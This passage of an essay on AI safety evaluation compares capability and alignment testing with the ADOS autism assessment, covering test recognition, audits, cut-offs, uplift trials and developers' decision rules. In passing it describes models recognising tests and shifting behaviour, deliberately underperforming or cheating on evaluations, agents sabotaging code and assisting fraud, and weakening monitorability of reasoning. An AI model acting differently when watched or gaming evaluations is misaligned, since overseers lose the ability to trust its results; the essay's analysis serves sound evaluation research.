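Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Their method assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Some of the apparent skill may also come from the choice of transcripts. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed, and Claude's generally looked more like real use to every model that judged them. A developer that used real transcripts from only one company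 could get a misleading result.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, found that how well models detect tests and how much they change their behaviour in response can diverge substantially. Evaluators therefore can't use a model's AUROC for detecting tests to correct its other scores.

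People often know they are taking the ADOS, too, and a fluent adult in an autism clinic almost certainly will. The adults whose results researchers used to set the cut-offs could also tell, so the cut-offs already reflect any usual effect of knowing. Evaluators have no such reference group for models. They want to predict a model's behavior in real use from its behavior in a test, and test data alone cannot show how far the two differ.

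Sometimes an evaluator cannot reach a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. A battery could leave less to the evaluator's discretion by publishing a rule, for example that a result is inconclusive if the model's outputs mention the test in more than 10% of runs.

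Such a rule would catch only models that mention being evaluated. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, an older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned this in 31% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though the shifts in behaviour had not disappeared. Visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide more generally. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent.

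### Automated audits as presses

Automated audits are probably the closest current equivalent to an ADOS press. One model, the auditor, plays a user over many turns and often also simulates the results of the other model's tool use. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. As in a press, the auditor creates an occasion for some behaviour and leaves the response open.

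*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives case studies of what frontier models have done as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such cases show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in normal use or whether one model is more prone to it than another. To compare models, evaluators would have to give each one the same opportunities to show the behaviour, as ADOS examiners try to do with the people they assess.

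A press for models could be simple. Suppose a model is helping with a small firm's accounts, and one invoice charges for goods that never arrived. The simulated user asks for a summary of the month. If the model doesn't mention the invoice, the user asks whether anything needs attention. If the model still doesn't mention it, the user asks directly about deliveries. The code is 0 if the model raises the problem unprompted, 1 if it does so after the general question, and 2 if only after the direct question or not at all.

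A code of 2 would still be ambiguous, because the model may not have noticed the problem. Evaluators could check this in a separate run by asking the model to match invoices against deliveries. If it finds the mismatch easily, its earlier silence is less likely to be due to inability. An ADOS examiner has no equally clear way to tell why a gesture is missing.

Being able to repeat a test is another advantage. If a model behaves in a certain way in 1% of runs, evaluators have about a 95% chance of seeing that behavior at least once in 300 independent runs. A child who has already acted out brushing their teeth can't do it again as if for the first time.

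The auditor's freedom is harder to deal with. Improvising and following a complete script have the same drawbacks as they do for an ADOS examiner, and a scripted question that ignores the model's last reply could also make the test easier to recognise. The storytelling task suggests a compromise in which designers fix the opening, the facts of the scenario and the number of prompts, and let the auditor choose its words in between. They would also need to report which auditor model they used, since a new version might be more persistent. The judge model's reliability would need checking too, as it would for any other test.

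Even a well-run audit would lack norms. A code of 2 on one ADOS item means little until it contributes to a total that researchers have compared with diagnoses. Nobody has shown that audit scores predict how models behave in real use. Developers' usage logs could help test this, but developers would need to find the relevant behaviour among a huge number of ordinary conversations.

### Which capability tests avoid these problems

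Most dangerous-capability tests score a finished piece of work, so evaluators don't have to interpret the model's manner. Whether an exploit opens a locked system or a protocol is correct doesn't depend on how the model described it, who the user seemed to be, or whether the conversation was pleasant. A transcript of an ADOS session would leave out part of the performance, but these tests score the text or code itself, which is what an attacker would use.

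These tests are not completely safe from the problems above. A model could recognise the test and underperform. Li and colleagues also note that it could cheat by exploiting its knowledge that it is being evaluated, which would make even a success misleading. Evaluators can catch much of this cheating by reading the logs of successful runs. They have no equally simple check on failures, so low scores need more supporting evidence than high ones.

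Persuasion tests are different because they are meant to detect a change in what someone believes. A reader who rates a transcript as persuasive is giving something like a rapport rating for a conversation they were not in. A better test measures participants' beliefs before and after they talk to the model, and compares them with people who had no such conversation. The result would still depend on the participants and the topic, so a score from one group might not hold for another.

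A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, so deception tests require evidence about what the model had reason to believe. Evaluators can sometimes get this evidence by putting the truth in a file that the model must open, then comparing the model's report with the log. RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI published in June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, in five languages and in both speech and text. Evaluators need much less interpretation to score these answers, because an AI system that claims to be human is wrong. A system that passes might still deceive people about other things.

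Tests of disposition, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked, are affected the most. Their results depend on the scenario, the apparent user, and whether the model treats the situation as real. A battery could still include these tests, but for now it should report how often each behaviour occurred under stated conditions instead of summing the codes. For the accounts example, it might report that the model pointed out the false invoice unprompted in 240 of 300 runs, and give the figure for each type of user.

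## Setting the cut-off

To reach a verdict from a test battery, evaluators must first decide what score is too high. ADOS researchers chose their cut-offs by testing people whose diagnoses they already knew. Nobody can do the same for dangerous AI capabilities, so AI evaluators have to justify a cut-off in some other way.

### Deriving an ADOS cut-off

*The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Module 4* (Hus and Lord, 2014) revised the cut-off for fluent adults. Hus and Lord started with 437 assessments, each with a best-estimate clinical diagnosis. Of these, 347 were of autistic people and 90 were of people who were not autistic. Most people in the second group had another condition, such as an anxiety disorder or an intellectual disability, which made them harder to tell apart from the autistic group than healthy volunteers would have been.

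Next, the researchers chose which items would count, and the data did not settle all of these choices. A social item normally qualified if no more than 20% of people with a diagnosis of autism scored 0 on it and no more than 20% of non-autistic people scored 2 or 3. Hus and Lord made four exceptions for items that were important in theory and already counted in other modules. On one of these, 37% of the autism group scored 0. They also left out one item that met the rule because it made the test flag too many non-autistic people.

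They then added up each person's scores on the 15 chosen items and calculated sensitivity and specificity. A cut-off of 8 flagged 90.5% of the autistic group (sensitivity) and cleared 82.2% of the others (specificity), ten percentage points more than the old algorithm cleared. The specificity figure comes from only 90 non-autistic cases, so it could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

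A larger sample shows the trade-off more clearly. Hong, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Replication study for ADOS-2 cut-offs to assist evaluation of autism spectrum disorder*, analysed 3,144 evaluations of children at a specialist autism clinic in the United States. Half of the evaluations used Module 3, with these results:

| Module 3 cut-off | Autistic children flagged | Other children cleared |
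|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 61% |
| 7 (the manual's lower cut-off) | 95% | 73% |
| 8 | 88% | 78% |
| 9 (the manual's higher cut-off) | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 72% | 87% |

No cut-off in the table has both the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity, so researchers need a rule for choosing. When Chojnicka and Pisula adapted the test for Poland, they looked for a sensitivity of at least 80% and then the highest specificity. That rule gives a cut-off of 9 when applied to the American table, whereas Hong and colleagues considered 7 optimal for the same children.

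The Polish researchers kept the American items but set different cut-offs. Their cut-off for Module 4 is 6, so an adult who scores 7 is above the cut-off in Poland but below the one Hus and Lord chose. Culture may explain part of this difference, but the samples also differed. Of the 208 people in the Polish comparison group, 130 were typically developing, and the researchers avoided including people with ADHD, anxiety disorders or depression. Each module also had only about 40 people in each group, so chance could have moved a cut-off by a point or two.

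The last step is replication, because a cut-off chosen to suit one sample tends to do worse on the next. *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations* pooled two later studies of Module 4 and found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 63%, well below the original figures. A cut-off's error rates depend partly on who takes the test, and psychiatric patients are harder to classify than most research participants, so the lower figures don't show that Hus and Lord chose a bad cut-off. The same review found much better figures for the Toddler Module, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%.

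### Two cut-offs in a working clinic

Across all the evaluations that Hong and colleagues studied, the manual's two cut-offs sorted the results like this:

| Result | Evaluations | Share with an autism diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below both cut-offs | 962 | 6% |
| Between the cut-offs | 358 | 56% |
| At or above the higher cut-off | 1,824 | 88% |

The lower cut-off flagged 97% of the autistic children and 29% of the others. A clinician could infer almost nothing about the diagnosis from a score in the middle band. The proportion of children in the band who were autistic also varied by group. Among children with fewer than five words, 79% of those in the band were autistic. Among children aged five or over who took Module 2, the band is a single score wide, and 3 of the 14 children in it were autistic.

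These figures may somewhat overstate the test's accuracy. The clinicians knew the ADOS result when they made the diagnosis, so the test helped to produce the diagnoses it was checked against. But most of the examiners had not met the research standard for scoring, which could have made the test look less accurate than it is.

### How often a positive result is right

A clinician with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the child is autistic. Sensitivity and specificity don't give the answer alone, because it also depends on prevalence, the share of autistic children among those who take the test:

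chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the American clinic, the test had a sensitivity of .97 and a specificity of .71, and about 60% of the evaluations ended in an autism diagnosis. At those rates, 600 of every 1,000 children would be autistic, and the test would flag 582 of them. It would also flag 116 of the other 400, so a positive result would be right about 83% of the time.

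Now suppose a school gives the same test, with the same cut-off, to 1,000 pupils, of whom 5% are autistic. The test flags about 49 of the 50 autistic pupils and about 276 of the other 950, so only about 15% of the pupils it flags are autistic.

Cochrane's *How accurate are diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder in preschool children?* (2018) put the sensitivity of the ADOS at .94 and its specificity at .80, in studies where 74% of the children were autistic. At that prevalence, about 93% of positive results are correct. With the same accuracy and a prevalence of 5%, about 20% would be correct. The review warns that overdiagnosis is likely where autism is less common. It also found that accuracy was lower when studies at high risk of bias were excluded.

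The same arithmetic applies to AI models. A developer might run a battery on every minor update as well as on each new flagship model. If few of the updates are dangerous, most of the updates the battery flags will be safe, even if it works as designed. Evaluators can't confidently correct for this, because nobody knows what share of models is dangerous.

### Scores close to the line

A score also contains some measurement error. Hus and Lord used the standard formula:

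standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If ADOS totals have a reliability of .90 and a standard deviation of 5 points, which are realistic values, the standard error is 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points. Suppose a person's true score, the average over many examiners, is one point above the cut-off. If the errors follow a normal curve, each examiner has about a 26% chance of putting the person below the cut-off. The chance that two independent examiners put the person in different categories is then 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 39%.

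For a person three points above the cut-off, two examiners disagree about 6% of the time. Most people score further from the cut-off than that, so a test can have excellent overall reliability and still be a poor guide in borderline cases. A reliability of .90 is also generous for a single examiner. The Swedish clinicians' ratings imply about .64, which gives a standard error of 3 points. Two examiners would then disagree 47% of the time about a person one point from the cut-off, close to the 50% expected from tossing coins.

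Converting the total to the ten-point comparison score doesn't remove the problem. Hus and Lord give a 95% confidence interval of 2.16 points either side of the score. An adult with a comparison score of 4, the lowest in the autism spectrum range, could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 2 to 6.

Moving a cut-off can also change how well two tests agree. *Behavioral Assessment Reliability in Clinical Phenotyping and Biomarker Research for Autism* (Perez-Benavides, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ADOS with the ADI-R, a long interview with a parent, in three research datasets. The two tests gave the same classification for 65 to 80% of participants, depending on the dataset and the thresholds. At one common set of thresholds, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa between .03 and .11).

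The low kappa probably makes the agreement look worse than it is, because these datasets consisted largely of people likely to be autistic, and such an imbalance lowers kappa. The interview also asks about early childhood, while the ADOS records current behaviour. Golden, Sideridis and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children*, found that each test did well against a best-estimate diagnosis. Still, researchers who report agreement at one pair of thresholds should also report it at neighbouring ones.

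### When an item works differently for different groups

A single cut-off is fair only if a given score means much the same for everyone. Kalb, Singh and colleagues (2022) checked this in 6,269 children in *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*. They counted an item as biased if children with the same overall level of autistic behaviour tended to get different codes on it depending on their race or sex.

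Researchers ran 140 tests for bias in individual items and found it in 16, about 11%. At the usual 5% level, around seven would turn up by chance. Most effects were small, but the item on unusual hand movements worked differently for boys and girls in all three modules, generally in a way that would understate autism in girls. There was also a large effect on the item about repetitive interests for Black children who took Module 2. Together, the biases changed the total score by less than one point.

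An average shift of under a point matters little for most children, though it could change the category of a child right at the cut-off. The direction of the shift is also unsettled. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* (2025) studied 735 children and found three biased items in Module 3. These items tended to overstate autism in Black and Asian children, but none of them counts towards the classification.

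This method matches children on their answers to the rest of the same test, so it would find nothing if every item understated autism in girls by the same amount. Williams (2022), in *Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)*, points out that researchers based the diagnostic criteria and tests on samples of mostly white boys, so such a shared bias is possible.

Evaluators could look for biased tasks in a battery for AI models in much the same way. If models from one developer do far better on a task than other models of equal overall ability, the task may have been in their training data. But Kalb and colleagues studied thousands of children, and there are only a few dozen frontier models. Evaluators could find a grossly unfair task but would miss most smaller biases.

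### No known cases

Evaluators can compute a model's score precisely, but they can't say what share of dangerous models a given cut-off would catch, because they know of no model that has enabled a catastrophe.

Harmless models are also hard to identify. Huge numbers of people have used older models without causing a catastrophe, but perhaps few of them tried to, or safeguards hindered those who did, or they lacked equipment that no model could supply. A model with this record may be safe to release again under the same conditions, but it might still help a capable attacker.

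ADOS researchers have occasionally had too few people in one of the groups they compare. When Dow and colleagues set cut-offs for the BOSA, their Module 1 sample included very few non-autistic people. The 100% specificity they found therefore meant little, so they chose a cut-off that kept sensitivity at around 90%. Evaluators of AI models could do the reverse and set the cut-off just above the scores of models that have caused no apparent harm.

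Developers already do something similar when they compare a new model with one they have released safely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if the old model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, the new one needs similar safeguards. The comparison takes little effort and is sensible for weaker models. For a new frontier model, it mostly confirms that the model is stronger than its predecessors, which the developer already knew. It can't show how much stronger a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

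### Calibrating against human uplift

The best substitute for known cases is probably an uplift trial, because it measures something close to the harm itself. Evaluators could use such trials to calibrate a cheaper battery. Suppose five models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% on the battery, and in trials they raise novices' success rate by 0, 1, 3, 18 and 30 percentage points. The evaluators would have good reason to put the cut-off between 50 and 65%. They could then give the next model the battery first, and run a trial only if its score fell near that range.

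The main difficulty is that a trial needs many people. Suppose 30 novices work without the model and 30 with it, and their success rates are 20% and 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the model may have doubled their chances or done nothing. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point difference.

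Uplift is much harder to detect when success is rare. A model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 3% would triple the number who succeed, but evaluators would need more than 750 people per group to detect this reliably. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence for a high cut-off. Evaluators should have to report the largest uplift that the trial's results can't rule out.

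Trials also use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker. Because trials are slow, developers may have released a stronger model by the time the results arrive. Trials are still useful for calibration, since the battery needs only a stable relationship between its scores and uplift. But if newer models help people in ways that older ones couldn't, evaluators will have to establish that relationship again.

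### Expert scores and expert judgement

A cheaper option is to give the battery's tasks to human experts and use their score as the cut-off. Anyone can understand what it means for a model to match a virologist on a set of virology questions, and evaluators can measure the human score before they test the model. The cut-off depends heavily on who the experts are, how much time they get, and whether they may look things up. An average also hides differences among the experts, since a panel's best member may score twice as high as its typical member.

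Even a well-measured expert score doesn't establish how much expertise makes a model dangerous. A model could beat virologists at written questions and still be unable to help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. It could also score below the virologists overall but supply the one piece of advice that a novice needs.

Designers of professional exams can use the Angoff method to set a pass mark without known cases. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. If the averages for five questions are .9, .7, .6, .4 and .2, the pass mark is 2.8 out of 5, or 56%. Panels often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

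For a capability battery, the borderline candidate would be a model just able to give a novice serious help with a weapon. The method is difficult to apply here because no biologist has worked with a model known to be borderline in this sense, whereas medical examiners have taught many borderline students. Models' uneven abilities make a borderline model even harder to picture. A panel might do better with questions about the novice, such as which tasks an adviser would have to get right before the novice could continue.

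The panel's disagreement also shows how uncertain the cut-off is. If three experts propose cut-offs of 40, 55 and 70%, the average is 55%, with a standard error of nearly nine points. A developer that published only the average would make the cut-off look much more certain than it is. The developer could also influence the result by choosing the panel, so an outside body should choose it. The panel should finish its work before anyone knows the new model's score.

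### Working backwards from an attack

A threat model describes, step by step, how someone might cause a particular harm. Evaluators can use it to work out which abilities matter most. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice's chances of completing them are 50%, 50%, 10% and 40%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 1%. A model that raises the third figure from 10% to 50% increases the overall chance to 5%, while one that raises the first from 50% to 90% increases it only to 1.8%.

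In this example the battery should have a separate cut-off for the third step. With a single total, a model that does very well on the easy steps and badly on the hard one could get the same score as a much more dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such hard steps bottlenecks and relies on domain experts to identify them.

The arithmetic depends on accurate estimates. If the novice's true chance at the third step is 30%, the model's help matters much less. Attackers may also find a route that the experts didn't consider. Evaluators can avoid guessing which step is the bottleneck by simulating most of an attack, but then they again have to recruit many participants.

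Evaluators could reasonably use the threat model to choose the tasks and have an expert panel set a provisional cut-off. Experts' scores on the same tasks would show whether the panel had badly misjudged how hard the tasks were. Evaluators would then adjust the cut-off as results from uplift trials accumulated. The first cut-off might be badly wrong, but outsiders could see how it was set and what evidence would change it.

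### Numbers that developers already use

Developers attach a few numbers to their thresholds, and the support for these numbers varies a lot. Some come from human scores, such as the experts' average on the image-based virology questions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. A comparison with experts is easy to interpret, but Mythos 5.1 scored so far above them that the comparison no longer distinguishes between frontier models.

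The 0.80 mark on Anthropic's long virology tasks doesn't decide anything by itself, so it serves more as a reference point than as a cut-off like those in the ADOS. To use it as a cut-off, Anthropic would need evidence of how much more a model scoring 0.85 helps people than one scoring 0.75.

xAI's limit, an answer to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, is a statement of how much failure the company will tolerate from its safeguards. Whether 1 in 20 is low enough depends on what the answers contain and how often people can try again. Sample size matters here as well. A model would have to withhold answers to 59 out of 59 randomly chosen questions to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1 in 20.

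Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is compressing two years of progress into one, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the company's policy. This threshold is easy to understand and tied to an outcome that matters, but it is hard to measure. Someone has to decide how much progress a normal year contains. Judging whether progress has doubled also requires a scale with equal units, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has one.

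According to the same summary, the current policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. This is understandable, given how little anyone can do to calibrate a cut-off, but it leaves more to the company's own judgement than a fixed number would.

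### How many tasks a cut-off needs

Even a well-justified cut-off will misclassify models if the battery is too short. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, and a model would solve 55% of all the tasks that evaluators might have set. They give it 50 of these tasks, chosen at random. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 50) ≈ 0.07

The model's true rate is five points above the cut-off, or about 0.7 standard errors. Even with 50 items, the usual normal approximation gives it about a 24% chance of scoring below the cut-off and being cleared by luck. An exact calculation gives about 20%, because a score of exactly 25 out of 50 still reaches the cut-off.

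To bring this down to 5%, evaluators need about 270 independent tasks by the approximation, or about 250 by the exact calculation. Twenty variants of one hacking problem don't count as twenty independent tasks, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others. If a battery's 270 tasks are variants of only 27 problems, its precision may be closer to that of a much shorter test.

Running the same 50 tasks again doesn't solve this, because a model mostly gets the same result each time it tries a task. The battery will look reliable, but the score may still be too low because the model happens to be bad at those 50 tasks. Repeated runs reduce only the random variation between attempts at the same task, so evaluators have to add tasks to reduce the error from which ones they chose.

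Running hundreds of tasks is practical when a program can mark them, but not when they require expert red-teaming or take a person several days. Evaluators could save effort by testing in stages. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the model scores close to an area of concern. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that solves 5 of the first 50 tasks is clearly below it, while one that solves 27 needs the full set. The rule for continuing should be published in advance, because otherwise a developer could stop whenever the running score looked good.

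### Misses, false alarms and an uncertain band

Whoever sets the cut-off also has to decide which kind of error is worse. According to Cochrane, a child whom the ADOS misses may go without early help, while a wrong diagnosis may distress the family and lead to treatment the child doesn't need.

In Hong and colleagues' Module 3 data, a cut-off of 9 missed 141 autistic children and wrongly flagged 140 others, while a cut-off of 7 missed 41 and wrongly flagged 219. The lower cut-off therefore finds 100 more autistic children but adds 79 false alarms. It is the better choice unless a false alarm is clearly worse than a miss. No statistical method can determine whether it is, and parents, clinicians and health services might well disagree.

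For AI the costs are far less equal. A false alarm might delay a release by some weeks, or add safeguards that annoy legitimate biologists. A miss could contribute to mass deaths. In the simplest calculation, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 1%. This is a reason for a low cut-off, but false alarms also do harm. If a battery flags every new model, people will start to treat its alarms as a formality, and strict safeguards on harmless models hold up useful research. The developer bears most of the burden of false alarms, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so the developer shouldn't decide alone how much worse a miss is.

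A battery could also have two cut-offs, like the ADOS, with an uncertain band between them. Evaluators could base the band's width on sampling error. With a central cut-off of 50% and 50 tasks, a band from 38 to 62% would contain about nine out of ten scores from a model whose true rate is 50%. With 250 tasks, the band could shrink to between 45 and 55%. These widths account only for sampling error. Doubts about where the cut-off belongs would justify a wider band, and the serious harm a miss could do would justify extending it further down.

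The band adds a second line for people to argue over, and a model just below the lower edge hardly differs from one just above it, but the consequences at each edge can be smaller than at a single cut-off. Below the band, the developer could release the model with ordinary safeguards. Above it, the strict safeguards would apply. Within it, the developer would apply the strict safeguards provisionally and run the longer battery or an uplift trial. An inconclusive result would leave those safeguards in place, so the developer would need better evidence to lift them.

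## From score to decision

Two organisations can get the same score from the same battery and still make different decisions. Autism researchers have documented this at clinics whose examiners had all trained to a common standard.

### Similar scores, different diagnoses

*A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 university sites recruiting families for a genetic study. The sites assessed 2,102 children aged 4 to 18 with the ADOS and the ADI-R, a long interview with a parent. Clinicians at the sites then gave each child a best-estimate diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger syndrome or pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified, which were separate categories at the time.

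The scores differed little between sites. Differences between sites accounted for at most 7% of the variation in any measure (an intraclass correlation of .07). The diagnoses varied far more. At two sites, fewer than half of the children received a diagnosis of autistic disorder, and at another site all of them did.

Lord and colleagues used classification trees to see how the clinicians were deciding. A tree predicts the diagnosis from a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a child's verbal IQ is above 80, and a computer picks the questions and cut-offs that predict best. The trees showed that clinicians at different sites gave different weights to verbal IQ, language level and the core features of autism, and used different cut-offs, so a child's category depended partly on which university assessed them.

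All of these children already had an autism spectrum diagnosis and had met the criteria on both instruments. The clinicians disagreed about which kind of autism a child had, and they might have agreed much better on whether a child was autistic at all. The project also deliberately gave them no training in diagnosis, so the study can't show how much training would have helped. But the clinicians still chose different diagnoses even though their measurements were standardised. Two AI developers that shared a battery, a scoring guide and a certified set of graders could differ in the same way. At the same score of 0.82, one might add safeguards and the other might release the model.

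Lord and colleagues thought the results supported dropping the subtypes and describing each person's core features, language and cognitive function instead. The American Psychiatric Association merged the three subtypes into one category in 2013. Similarly, if evaluators can't reliably tell two AI risk tiers apart, a developer's framework could merge them and require the stricter safeguards for both.

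### Why an ADOS result never decides alone

The ADOS-2 manual requires clinicians to combine the classification with the person's developmental history, accounts from people who know them, and other assessments. Clinicians must never use the classification alone, even though clinics could make their decisions agree by deciding on the ADOS total alone.

One reason is that a diagnosis requires signs from early childhood and difficulties in everyday life, and an examiner sees neither in a session of under an hour. Some repetitive behaviours are also infrequent and may not occur during the session. A high total can come from another condition, as it did for many of the adults with schizophrenia in the study by Trevisan and colleagues. A child may also be ill or frightened on the day.

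At the American clinic that Hong and colleagues studied, clinicians made a diagnosis that went against a clear ADOS result in about 10% of cases. Nobody can say how many of these diagnoses were correct, because researchers check the test against the clinicians' diagnosis.

A capability score similarly doesn't show how well the safeguards work, who will have access to the model, or whether the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit its abilities. Someone has to consider these too, but they could do so by following a rule.

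### The case for mechanical rules

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement, while in mechanical prediction, a formula or table always gives the same answer for the same facts. People may still supply those facts, as ADOS examiners do when they code behaviour. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the mechanical method did about as well as the experts or better.

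Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when there were nearly a hundred such studies with much the same result. One of their examples is detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A simple rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. From the same data, experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly and inexperienced ones 63%. When the researchers also gave them the rule's answer, the experienced clinicians improved to 75% and the inexperienced ones to 68%, still below the 83% they would have reached by always accepting that answer.

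*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to mechanical prediction when they had interview information.

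These researchers could usually check predictions against later outcomes, such as whether a patient relapsed, and many had used earlier outcomes to build the formula. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to learn from. This weakens the case for a formula but doesn't remove it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that formulas that weight every relevant factor equally often still beat experts. Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency, which the clinicians at the 12 sites lacked.

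Meehl also gave the best-known objection to following a formula blindly. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include. For a capability battery, the equivalent might be discovering that the test answers were in the model's training data, or that a newly published laboratory method removes the step at which every novice used to fail.

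However, experts tend to treat too many cases as broken legs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula because anyone can check it and its effect is obvious. An evaluator's impression that a model "doesn't really understand" the biology is a much weaker reason to set aside a high score.

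Forensic psychologists developed a middle course, called structured professional judgement, for assessing the risk of violence. In the HCR-20, a widely used example, an assessor codes 20 risk factors, such as past violence and problems with substance use, on a three-level scale. The assessor then considers how the factors fit together and rates the risk as low, moderate or high, without a cut-off score. All assessors therefore consider the same factors and leave a record that a colleague can challenge. Researchers have not settled whether the final rating predicts violence better than adding up the factor scores.

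### How three developers decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use something closer to structured judgement than a mechanical rule. At OpenAI, the internal safety group judges whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee can reverse the chief executive's decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's two decision-makers is its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who is also a co-founder.

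Anthropic's policy used to be more mechanical. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or already had the stricter safeguards. But if Anthropic needed those safeguards and couldn't implement them immediately, it only had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Since the February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

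Other companies' behaviour can also affect the decision. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A rival's release is not much like a broken leg, because it doesn't change what the model can do, although it may reduce the extra harm that releasing the model would cause. It also gives a developer under commercial pressure a convenient reason to go ahead.

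All three companies publish some of their reasoning. Anthropic's policy includes rules for redacting its Risk Reports and having outsiders review them. OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each domain and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary. Google DeepMind has published reports on individual models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, and its 2025 framework says the company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Readers learn what each company decided and at least some of its reasons, but the company controls how much of the evidence they see.

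### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

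Anthropic had struggled to apply this threshold all year. By February, models were reaching the top scores on its tests, so it based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

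Anthropic's next assessment was close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

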